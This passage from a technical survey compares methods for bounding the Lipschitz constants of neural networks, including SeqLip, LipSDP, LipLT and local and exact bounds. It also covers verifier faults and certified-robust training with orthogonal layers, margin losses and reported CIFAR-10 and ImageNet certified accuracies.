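SeqLip, which Virmaux and Scaman introduced in 2018, uses the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ. The matrices U and V are orthogonal, and Σ contains the singular values. For two layers with a diagonal matrix D of activation slopes between them,

‖W₂ D W₁‖ = ‖Σ₂ V₂ᵀ D U₁ Σ₁‖,

because the outer matrices U₂ and V₁ᵀ preserve length. The columns of U₁ are the directions in which W₁ sends its stretched output, and the columns of V₂ are the directions that W₂ stretches. The product of the two norms assumes that the strongest directions coincide. SeqLip instead computes the largest value of the expression over all D with entries between 0 and 1.

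For deeper networks, SeqLip bounds each pair of neighbouring layers separately and multiplies the bounds. Each middle layer belongs to two pairs, so the square roots of its singular values are used in each. The resulting bound accounts for misalignment between neighbouring layers but not across longer stretches of the network.

In the worked example, the network after the transform has W₁ = diag(0.5, 3) and W₂ = (1, 1). Its gradient norm is largest when both units are active, where the gradient is (0.5, 3) and its norm is about 3.04. This is the network's true Lipschitz constant, while the product of the layers' spectral norms is about 4.24.

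The maximum always occurs where every entry of D is 0 or 1, but a layer with 100 ReLUs has 2¹⁰⁰ such matrices. Large networks therefore need a greedy search, which can stop below the maximum, so its result may not be a valid upper bound. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* reports SeqLip estimates of 72,000 for a seven-layer MNIST network, 7,000 for an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network and 174 million for AlexNet. For VGG-16, a larger ImageNet classifier, SeqLip had not finished after 48 hours.

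### LipSDP: slope limits as quadratic constraints

LipSDP, from the 2019 paper by Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, avoids the search over activation patterns. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δz = W₁Δx be the resulting change before the activations and Δφ the change after them. A ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so Δφᵢ lies between 0 and Δzᵢ for every unit i, and therefore

Δφᵢ (Δzᵢ − Δφᵢ) ≥ 0.

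For the network W₂φ(W₁x), LipSDP looks for non-negative weights tᵢ and the smallest number ρ such that

‖W₂Δφ‖² + 2 Σ tᵢ Δφᵢ (Δzᵢ − Δφᵢ) ≤ ρ ‖Δx‖²

for all vectors Δx and Δφ. The sum cannot be negative for changes that the network can actually produce, so ‖W₂Δφ‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² and √ρ is a sound bound. Both sides are quadratic, so the condition says that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Minimising ρ under this condition is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

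For the worked example, the weights 37 and 37/36 satisfy the condition with ρ = 9.25. The bound is √9.25 ≈ 3.04, which is again exact.

The matrix grows with the number of units, which limits LipSDP to small networks. In the comparison with SeqLip, LipSDP ran on the MNIST network only after the researchers split the network at its pooling layers and multiplied the bounds for the pieces. This gave a bound of 67,000, slightly below SeqLip's 72,000. LipSDP ran out of memory on the CIFAR-10 network, AlexNet and VGG-16.

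### LipLT: recentring the activation

Fazlyab and colleagues developed LipLT, which uses the same slope limits but needs only matrix norms. Consider a layer with a linear shortcut,

h(x) = Hx + Gφ(Wx),

where the slopes of φ lie between α and β, with 0 ≤ α ≤ β. Adding the constants of the two branches gives the naive bound ‖H‖ + β‖G‖‖W‖. This bound ignores the fact that φ never slopes downwards.

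LipLT subtracts a line with the average slope from the activation:

ψ(z) = φ(z) − ((α + β)/2) z.

The slopes of ψ lie between −(β − α)/2 and (β − α)/2, so its Lipschitz constant is at most (β − α)/2. For ReLU, ψ(z) = |z|/2. Moving the subtracted line into the linear part leaves the function unchanged:

h(x) = (H + ((α + β)/2) GW) x + Gψ(Wx).

Bounding the two terms separately gives

L_LT = ‖H + ((α + β)/2) GW‖ + ((β − α)/2) ‖G‖‖W‖.

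The first norm is at most ‖H‖ + ((α + β)/2)‖G‖‖W‖ by the triangle inequality. Adding the second term gives the naive bound, so the LipLT bound is never looser than the naive one.

The function x − ReLU(x) has H = 1, G = −1 and W = 1. The naive bound is 1 + 1 = 2, whereas LipLT gives |1 − ½| + ½ = 1. The function equals x for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones, so its true constant is also 1. LipLT gives a smaller bound because it lets the shortcut and the ReLU branch partly cancel in the linear term before taking a norm.

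For a ReLU layer without a shortcut, the LipLT bound is the average of ‖GW‖ and ‖G‖‖W‖. In the worked example this is (3.04 + 4.24)/2 ≈ 3.64. For the earlier network with 100 hidden units and alternating output weights, the product of the two weight matrices is zero, so LipLT gives 50 instead of 100. The true Lipschitz constant is 50 for the worst choice of biases, but only 1 when the biases are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The bound is 50 in both cases because LipLT ignores biases.

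Three weight matrices with ReLUs between them have the bound

¼ ( ‖W₂W₁W₀‖ + ‖W₂W₁‖‖W₀‖ + ‖W₂‖‖W₁W₀‖ + ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖‖W₀‖ ).

This is the average over all ways of grouping neighbouring matrices, and the pattern holds for any depth. One grouping always gives the full product of the layer norms, so with k ReLU layers the bound is at least 1/2ᵏ of that product. For ten of the wide random layers from the previous section, each with norm 2, the product is 1,024 and the LipLT bound is about 160. The bound still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.6 per layer instead of 2.

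Fazlyab and colleagues compared the bounds on convolutional networks they had trained with LipLT in the loss. The table gives √2 L, which limits how fast the difference between two scores can change.

| Dataset | Weight layers | Product | LipLT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 2,760 | 420 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 139.8 | 23.4 | 6.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 2,057 | 60.4 | 34 |

Bounding each score difference directly further lowered the average LipLT value on MNIST, from 420 to 64. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, the product bound certified barely 1% of the MNIST test images, while LipLT gave a certified accuracy of 63% on the same network.

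For a network with k layers, the product bound requires k norms and LipLT requires on the order of k². A graphics processor can compute many of these norms in parallel, so LipLT's running time grows only linearly with k. Fazlyab and colleagues compute the norms by power iteration, so a strict certificate would need sound upper bounds on those norms instead.

### Units that can switch inside a ball

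A global bound must allow for every ReLU switching on and off. Near a particular image, many ReLUs stay on or stay off, and local methods use this to tighten the bound.

Fast-Lip (Weng et al., 2018) first bounds the input of every ReLU over a ball around the image. It then bounds each entry of the score's gradient. Units that are always on contribute a fixed amount, units that are always off contribute nothing, and units that can switch contribute anything between zero and their full amount.

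A local bound takes the biases into account, as the network with biases 1, 2, 3 and so on shows. For x within 0.4 of −2, only the unit with bias 2 can switch. The unit with bias 1 is off, and the other 98 are on, with slopes that cancel. The total slope is therefore between 0 and 1, and the local bound of 1 is exact. If the ball is large enough for all 100 units to switch, the bound rises to 50.

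*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* uses the fact that a certificate compares every perturbed image with one nominal image. Suppose a ReLU receives y₀ at the nominal image and at most ȳ anywhere in the ball. The largest ratio of its output change to its input change, measured from the nominal image, is

r = (ReLU(ȳ) − ReLU(y₀)) / (ȳ − y₀).

For a row of weights a and a ball of radius ε, the upper limit is ȳ = y₀ + ε‖a‖. With y₀ = −0.3 and ‖a‖ = 2, the ratio depends on the radius as follows:

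| Radius ε | Highest input ȳ | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.85 |

The method multiplies each row of the weight matrix by its ratio, deletes the columns for inputs that are always zero, and takes the spectral norm of the result. Multiplying ε by this norm gives the radius for the next layer.

For one MNIST image, the method certified a radius of 0.052, about 100 times the radius from the product bound. For one CIFAR-10 image, it certified 0.0042, about 11 times the radius from the product bound. The nearest adversarial example found for the CIFAR-10 image was 2.6 away, so the true distance to the decision boundary could be about 600 times the certified radius.

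ECLipsE-Gen-Local (2025) adds local information to the semidefinite approach. It narrows each unit's slope limits to the range possible for inputs in the ball, then replaces the single large matrix condition with a sequence of small ones, solved layer by layer.

Local bounds remain loose when they ignore how the outputs of different units are related. Troxell and colleagues use this to build difficult test cases for verifiers. In one, pairs of ReLUs receive the same signal s with different biases. For s between −1 and 1, the difference ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s) is always between 0 and 0.5. A method that treats the two units as independent bounds the first between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1, so it allows a difference as low as −1. With many such pairs, the total error can exceed the correct class's lead over the other classes and prevent a proof of robustness.

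### Exact values and why they are hard to compute

Mixed-integer programming removes this error by representing the exact behaviour of every ReLU. If a unit's input y is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, a variable a that must be 0 or 1 describes its output z:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ y − l(1 − a).

With a = 1 the inequalities force z = y, and with a = 0 they force z = 0. Units that cannot switch do not need the variable a. Jordan and Dimakis maximise the gradient norm under such constraints to obtain exact local Lipschitz constants for perturbations in ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

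One can also compute the certified radius without a Lipschitz constant. For each wrong class, Troxell and colleagues find the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that raises the wrong class's score to that of the correct class. The size of the smallest of these perturbations is the exact radius.

In the worst case, the solver has to try every combination of the switching variables. The problem is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. The following construction shows this by encoding maximum cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

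1. Create one ReLU for each of the n vertices, and let the output be the sum of all the ReLUs.
2. Create one input for each edge. It enters the ReLU at one end of the edge with weight 1 and the ReLU at the other end with weight −1.
3. Give each ReLU one further input of its own, with a small weight ε such that ε² < 1/n.

The extra inputs make the weight rows linearly independent, so every combination of active units occurs for some input. The gradient is the sum of the active units' weight rows. An edge adds 1 to the gradient's squared length if exactly one of its ends is active, and 0 otherwise. The squared length is therefore the number of edges between active and inactive vertices, plus ε² for each active unit. The ε² terms total less than 1, so rounding the squared Lipschitz constant down gives the size of the maximum cut.

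For a triangle with ε = 0.1, the squared constant is 2.02 and the maximum cut is 2. A fast general algorithm for exact constants would solve maximum cut, which is NP-hard, just as quickly. All output weights in this network are positive, so its output is a convex function of the input. This fits the result of *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* mentioned earlier.

### Running times and network sizes

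The researchers used different networks and hardware, so the table shows the scale each method reached but does not rank them.

| Method | Largest network in the tests | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqLip, greedy | AlexNet | 174 million, not guaranteed | over 48 hours for VGG-16, unfinished |
| LipSDP, split at pooling layers | seven-layer MNIST network | 67,000 | out of memory on larger networks |
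| LipLT | ten-layer Tiny-ImageNet network | 34 times below the product | order k² norms, partly in parallel |
| Analytical local bound | VGG-16 | radius 11 to 100 times larger on the small networks | 0.1 s (MNIST), 1 s (CIFAR-10), 16 s (AlexNet), 52 min (VGG-16) |
| Exact local constant | three hidden layers of 20 units | exact | 69 s on average |

The times for the analytical bound are for one image and one radius. A search for the best radius repeats the calculation several times.

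Troxell and colleagues (2026) wrote that modern verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters. However, in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call numerical Lipschitz bounds on standard pretrained networks "vacuous". Their tests include ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, but for these they use an estimate instead of a bound.

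### Adding the input transform

If the transform has finite slope limits, LipSDP and LipLT can treat it as an additional layer. In the worked example, T(x) = (tanh(2x₁), x₂/2) consists of the weights diag(2, 0.5) followed by tanh on the first entry and the identity on the second. Both functions have slopes between 0 and 1. The LipLT formula for three matrices gives a bound of 4.62 for the whole system, compared with the product bound of 8.49 and the true constant of 1.80.

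The bound falls further, to 2.45, when the same derivation uses the identity's exact slope, because recentring then leaves no nonlinear remainder for the second entry. Precise slope limits for each entry therefore matter most when a transform mixes linear and nonlinear operations.

A local method can instead track the set of transformed inputs that raw perturbations can reach. The composition rule holds locally if the network's constant is valid on this whole set. In the worked example, perturbations of length up to 0.5 around the raw input (1, 1) keep x₁ at least 0.5. The slope of tanh(2x₁) is then at most 0.84, so the transform's local constant is 0.84 instead of 2. Both ReLUs stay active, and the network's constant is 3.04. The local bound for the system is 0.84 × 3.04 ≈ 2.55.

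The score at (1, 1) is 1.98, which is 1.38 above the threshold of 0.6. Dividing 1.38 by the local constant of 2.55 gives 0.54, but that constant is valid only up to a radius of 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5. The global product gives a certified radius of only 0.16.

The set of reachable inputs is also useful when the transform has no finite Lipschitz constant, because a certificate can bound the scores over that set without using L_T. For rounding, a verifier can bound the scores over the range of levels each pixel can reach, instead of running the network on every combination of those levels as Chen, Wu and colleagues did. A mixed-integer programme can also represent rounding exactly, with a whole-number variable for each pixel's level.

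### Estimates and certified detection

CLEVER samples gradients inside a ball, whereas Fast-Lip and the analytical method account for every point in it. CLEVER draws many batches of random points, records the largest gradient norm in each batch, and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. Its estimate is the distribution's upper endpoint. The true constant can exceed this estimate, which explains the underestimates reported earlier.

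Zhang and colleagues use a local estimate to detect adversarial inputs. Let q(x) be the margin of a clean image x. Suppose an attack changes its class by moving it a distance of at most ε to x̂, where the margin is q(x̂). The difference between the two class scores must change by at least q(x) + q(x̂), so for any sound ℓ2 bound L,

q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 L ε.

Since margins are never negative, x̂ must have a margin of at most √2 Lε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin this small catches every successful attack within distance ε. It accepts only inputs whose certified radius exceeds ε. If the bound is loose, it also rejects most clean images.

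For ordinary pretrained networks, Zhang and colleagues replace L with an estimate L′ from a pair of nearby points. Starting from the received input z, a gradient attack searches within distance ε for a point z′ with a different label. If q(z′) denotes the lead of z's class at z′, which is negative after the label has changed, the simpler of their two detectors uses

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 ε)

and refuses the input if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 L′ε. Substituting L′ into this test reduces it to q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector thus refuses an input exactly when the search reaches a point where the label changes. Every successful adversarial image has such a point nearby, namely the clean image, but the search is not guaranteed to find one.

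The formal guarantee holds for an attacked image only if L′ is at least

(q(x) + q(x̂)) / (√2 ‖x̂ − x‖).

Suppose the clean image has a margin of 3, the attacked image has a margin of 0.2, and the distance between them and ε are both 0.5. The guarantee then requires L′ ≥ 4.5. If the search stops just across the boundary, where q(z′) = −0.1, it gives L′ = 0.42. The detector still rejects the image, but without a certificate. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "silently breaking the guarantee". Researchers can check the required value in an experiment, but a deployed system cannot, because the value depends on the clean image.

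On a standard VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, their detectors refused every successful attack in the tests, but only 62–82% of these refusals met the condition. Taking the largest of several estimates raised the certified share by up to 34.8 percentage points, but it also led to more refused clean images and took longer to run. False alarms were already common at larger radii. For ε = 0.5, their second detector, which also searches for a nearby point with a large margin, refused 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

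### Faults in verifiers

Rounding and programming errors, like those in the certifier that Tobler and colleagues examined, are hard to notice because most benchmarks do not include the correct answer for each test case. According to Troxell and colleagues, VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, uses a majority vote to settle some disagreements caused by numerical tolerances. If no verifier finds a valid counterexample, the competition treats the case as robust, which assumes that the verifiers are sound.

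To avoid this assumption, Troxell and colleagues use the contractive networks described earlier and several other constructions. In one of these, the first layers apply

x ↦ t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β)

to each input value. Between α and β both ReLUs are off, so the output is always t. If the allowed perturbations stay within this range, everything behind these layers receives a constant input. The network can then be arbitrarily deep and wide, and the prediction still cannot change.

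They tested five leading verifiers and report several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug in widely used tools. Tolerances matter most when the perturbation limit is just below the exact radius, because the correct class's lead can then be almost zero. A solver that accepts constraint violations of 10⁻⁶ cannot reliably distinguish a lead of 10⁻⁷ from a deficit of the same size. Test cases whose exact radius comes from a mixed-integer solver have the same problem, so cases proved by hand are stronger evidence of a fault in a verifier.

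## Training for certified robustness, and what the certificates show

A better calculation can only show how robust a trained network already is. Training can change the network so that the product bound is nearly exact and the margins are large relative to it. A large margin alone does not make a network robust. Brau and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at a CIFAR-10 image, but moving the image by about 0.07 in ℓ2 reduces that margin to zero. At the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

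Most certified training therefore fixes each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 and then enlarges the margins. The methods differ in how strictly they enforce this limit.

### Penalties and division by the norm

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for every weight matrix:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where F denotes the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength of the penalty. In terms of the singular values σᵢ of a square matrix W, this is (β/2) Σ(σᵢ² − 1)², which is zero only if W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on the penalty alone, with β and the step size both ½, is a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. Each step replaces σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999.

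The classification loss keeps the singular values from settling at exactly 1, as it does with the learned encoders described earlier. If this loss falls at a rate of 0.1 as one singular value grows, and β is ½, the total loss is lowest at σ ≈ 1.047, where the slopes of the classification loss and the penalty cancel. Certifying a Parseval network's robustness therefore still requires a sound calculation of its norms.

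Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018, divides a layer's weight matrix W by an estimate of its spectral norm before every use. If the estimate comes from power iteration, the layer's Lipschitz constant can be slightly above 1. A sound calculation after training can correct this.

Dividing by the spectral norm also leaves the ratios between the singular values unchanged, so diag(10, 1) becomes diag(1, 0.1). Ten such layers in a row preserve changes to the first coordinate but shrink changes to the second by a factor of 10¹⁰. The network therefore hardly responds to half of its input, even though the product bound of 1 is exact. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because all its singular values are 1.

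### An orthogonal layer in full

Parameterised layers compute an orthogonal matrix from weights that training can change freely. The block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, starts from a matrix V with m rows and n linearly independent columns, where n is smaller than m. The layer's weight matrix is

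W = I − 2P, with P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

P projects onto the space spanned by the columns of V. It is symmetric, and projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P² = P. It follows that

WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I,

and W is orthogonal whatever the entries of V. For V = (1, 2)ᵀ, VᵀV is 5 and W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It reverses (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves (2, −1) where it is. Gradient descent adjusts V, and the layer remains a reflection after every update.

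If V were square and invertible, P would be the identity and W would be −I for every V, so training could not change W. W is also always symmetric, so a single BRO layer cannot perform a quarter turn in the plane. Two BRO layers in a row can produce one, since two reflections combine into a rotation.

For convolutions, Lai and colleagues apply the formula separately at each frequency, with the conjugate transpose in place of Vᵀ. The resulting convolution preserves length on images that wrap around at their borders. To reduce the mixing of opposite borders, they pad the image with zeros and crop the output, which keeps the Lipschitz constant at most 1.

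Other constructions use the matrix exponential or an inverse square root instead of the reflection. Lai and colleagues point out that some of these rely on approximations that can break the guarantee. A truncated series for the exponential may leave a layer with a constant slightly above 1. In their tests, an iterative square root lost orthogonality when the parameters were badly conditioned, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

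### Orthogonal updates without a parameterisation

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train the orthogonal matrices in *LipNeXt* directly. An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix W non-orthogonal, so they instead multiply W by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix (Aᵀ = −A) computed from the gradient. Since exp(A) is orthogonal, its product with W is too.

To save time, they replace exp(A) with I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, and use longer series for larger updates. For a rotation by an angle θ, the short series gives a matrix of norm √(1 + θ⁴/4). At the largest update that uses this series, the norm exceeds 1 by about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so 10,000 steps would raise the norm of W by only 0.2%. At the end of every epoch, they compute the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ and reset W to UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. They also train in bfloat16,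 a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues caution that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

LipNeXt shifts some channels of the image by one pixel in each of the four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices, instead of using convolutions. Hu and colleagues justify this design with a theorem that a circular convolution of a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel merely shifts the image. The theorem needs an extra condition, because on a circle of three values the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves distances. It holds for kernels at most half as wide as the image, which includes the small kernels normally used. When the shifts were removed, information could not pass between neighbouring pixels,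 and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss can have margins too small to certify a useful radius. Lipschitz-margin training, by Tsuzuku and colleagues, adds √2 Lε to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where ε is the radius to certify. The loss is then low only if the correct class leads by clearly more than this amount.

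Suppose L = 1, ε = 0.5, and the correct class leads the only other class by 0.5. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.47. The offset of 0.71 turns the lead into a deficit of 0.21 and raises the loss to 0.80. If L is not fixed, training can reduce the loss by widening the lead or lowering L.

Later losses apply the offset differently. GloRo adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 Lε, so an image has a certified radius of at least ε if the extra class does not win. EMMA gives each wrong class its own offset, so the strictest margin requirement applies to the wrong class closest to the correct one.

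Certificate regularisation rewards a larger margin at every image without limit. The logit annealing loss, introduced by Lai and colleagues, instead multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class after the offset. With β = 2, the factor is 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0.01 for p = 0.9, so training concentrates on images with small margins.

They argue theoretically that a Lipschitz network lacks the capacity to give every image a large margin. Their theorem shows that the average loss is at least the error rate minus twice a measure of capacity, minus a small statistical term. But the only upper bound they give on that capacity is L/τ times the average length of the inputs, where τ is the width over which the loss falls from 1 to 0. A CIFAR-sized image with all values at 0.5 has length 27.7. For inputs of that length and L = τ = 1, the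 theorem's lower bound on the loss would be negative, which is uninformative because the loss is never negative.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. On ImageNet, changing only the loss raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%.

### Penalising the product itself

Kuang and colleagues leave the layer norms free and add the whole product to the loss:

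cross-entropy + λ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_k‖.

The MNIST network has two hidden layers of 128 units. Each unit outputs the cosine and the sine of its input. The squares of the two slopes sum to 1 everywhere, so no unit can become inactive.

With λ = 0.01, the product fell from 187.3 to 5.69. A search for steep pairs of inputs gave a lower bound of 5.18, so the true constant is between 5.18 and 5.69, and the product overestimates it by at most 10%. The paper's introduction gives a range of 5.5 to 6 for the constant, which does not match this range. The test error was 1.41%, slightly lower than the 1.70% without the penalty. The singular values of each matrix also moved closer to the largest one, as condition-number theory predicts.

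Rescaling the scores can make any Lipschitz constant small, so the useful measure is how many images receive a certificate. Kuang and colleagues measured this at several ℓ2 radii. An image counts towards the certified error at a given radius if the network misclassifies it or its certified radius is smaller than that.

| Radius | No penalty: error under attack | No penalty: certified error | Penalty: error under attack | Penalty: certified error |
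|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 1.94% | 14.47% | 1.52% | 1.76% |
| 1/8 | 2.83% | 100% | 1.93% | 3.34% |
| 1/2 | 13.04% | 100% | 4.90% | 31.60% |

The attack is PGD with 40 steps. For each network, the true error lies between the values in the two columns. With the penalty, this range is narrow at a radius of 1/8 but wide at 1/2.

Kuang and colleagues normalise the images without stating the scale. If they divide by 0.31, the usual standard deviation for MNIST, a radius of 0.5 is only about 0.15 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. They also say that the check compares the margin with the bound times the radius, without the factor √2. If their code also omits this factor, the certified errors reported for a radius of 0.5 apply to a radius of about 0.35.

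The choice of activation affected the certificates more than it affected accuracy. CReLU outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The figures for cosine and sine differ slightly from those above because they come from separate runs.

| Activation | Product bound | Test accuracy | Error under attack, radius 1/2 | Certified error, radius 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.37 | 98.25% | 7.96% | 46.05% |
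| CReLU | 5.49 | 98.51% | 5.44% | 28.18% |
| Cosine and sine | 5.66 | 98.60% | 4.90% | 31.31% |
| Absolute value | 5.00 | 98.34% | 7.15% | 21.81% |

The absolute value gave the best certificates in this table but was weaker under attack than CReLU or the cosine–sine pair, so better certificates do not necessarily mean better robustness to attack.

Penalising quantities other than the product reduced the error under attack but produced worse certificates. With a penalty on the Frobenius norms, the product stayed at 36, and 99.5% of the images were misclassified or had no valid certificate at a radius of 1/4. With the penalty on the product, this figure was 7.7%. The method was much less successful in ℓ∞. The product was more than three times the lower bound, and even at a radius of 1/32 the certified error was about 81%, compared with an error of 3% under attack.

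### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

BRONet, built from BRO layers, and LipNeXt have the highest reported certified accuracies among recent networks with a Lipschitz certificate. All radii in the table are in the ℓ2 norm. "Generated images" means the training set also included images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
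|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

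Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for a radius of 1. It has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier and much smaller Lipschitz network.

Radii are conventionally expressed as fractions of 255 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. *LipNeXt* leaves the details of its input scaling to its code. If a certifier ignored standardisation with standard deviations of 0.25, a reported radius of 36/255 would correspond to 9/255 on the original pixel scale.

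These radii are small even on the stated scale. A radius of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, allows each value to change by 0.65 grey levels, so the certificate does not cover brightening the whole image by one level. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the common size for ImageNet, a change of one grey level in every value has an ℓ2 length of 1.52, which exceeds even the radius of 1.

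Much of the progress comes from data and size. When Lai and colleagues put seven types of Lipschitz layer into similar networks and trained them with the same loss and generated images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Adding generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by almost eight points. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

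Enlarging a network mostly improves its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at small radii. When LipNeXt was trained with generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points but its certified accuracy at 72/255 by only 0.6. Without generated images, a larger LipNeXt had a lower certified accuracy at 108/255 than a smaller one (43.3% versus 45.9%). On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters and BRONet has 86 million, yet LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 36/255 is only half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with generated images.

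Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy measure different things, so the usual figures are not directly comparable, although accuracy under attack looks higher for a given size of perturbation. The strongest CIFAR-10 network in the AutoAttack tests described earlier kept 75.28% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. LipNeXt certifies 81.7% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which guarantees robustness only up to 0.65/255 in ℓ∞, about a twelfth of the AutoAttack budget. The AutoAttack figure is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound if the certificate is sound, so LipNeXt's true robust accuracy at 36/255 in ℓ2 lies between 81.7% and its clean accuracy of 92.7%.

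Empirical robustness also takes a lot of computation. According to Brau and colleagues, the leading adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 74% after training on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling law fitted to such networks levels off at about 90%, and approaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations.

### The cost in expressive power

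Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant are usually less accurate than ordinary ones. One explanation is that ReLU makes them less steep than the limit allows, because an inactive ReLU sets its component of the gradient to zero. If half of the units in each layer are inactive and the gradient is spread evenly across all the units, its length falls by a factor of √2 per layer, or 32 over ten layers, even when all the weight matrices are orthogonal.

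The absolute value |x| shows that this also restricts which functions a network can compute. Consider a hidden layer of ReLUs,

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + …,

in which the vectors a and w have length at most 1. For large positive x, only units with positive wᵢ contribute to the slope. For large negative x, only those with negative wᵢ do. The sizes of the two slopes therefore add up to at most Σ|aᵢ||wᵢ|, which is at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. But |x| has slopes of 1 and −1, whose sizes add up to 2. The closest such a network can come is |x|/2, although |x| is itself 1-Lipschitz.

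Sorting removes this limit. MaxMin, the version of GroupSort for pairs, replaces two values with the larger followed by the smaller. It only rearranges values, so it preserves the length of every gradient. With MaxMin between them, two layers whose weight matrices have norm 1 can compute |x|. The first layer produces (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer, with weights (1, −1)/√2, returns |x|.

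Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate every Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues note that the proof is for the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to the ℓ2 norm, which most certificates use. LipNeXt's activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. When it takes the absolute value of half of the channels, it is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation of the inputs and outputs. Using three quarters of the channels instead worked slightly better on CIFAR-10.

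ReLU networks can also reach full steepness if they use residual layers. For example, x − 2 ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. The weakness therefore comes from stacking norm-limited ReLU layers without residual connections.

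*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune et al., 2022) disputes that the constraint itself reduces accuracy. It argues that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit arbitrarily difficult decision boundaries, and that the settings of the loss control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In support of the first claim, dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier with the same predictions. For two classes, the signed distance to the decision boundary is a better score, because it is 1-Lipschitz and its certificate is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

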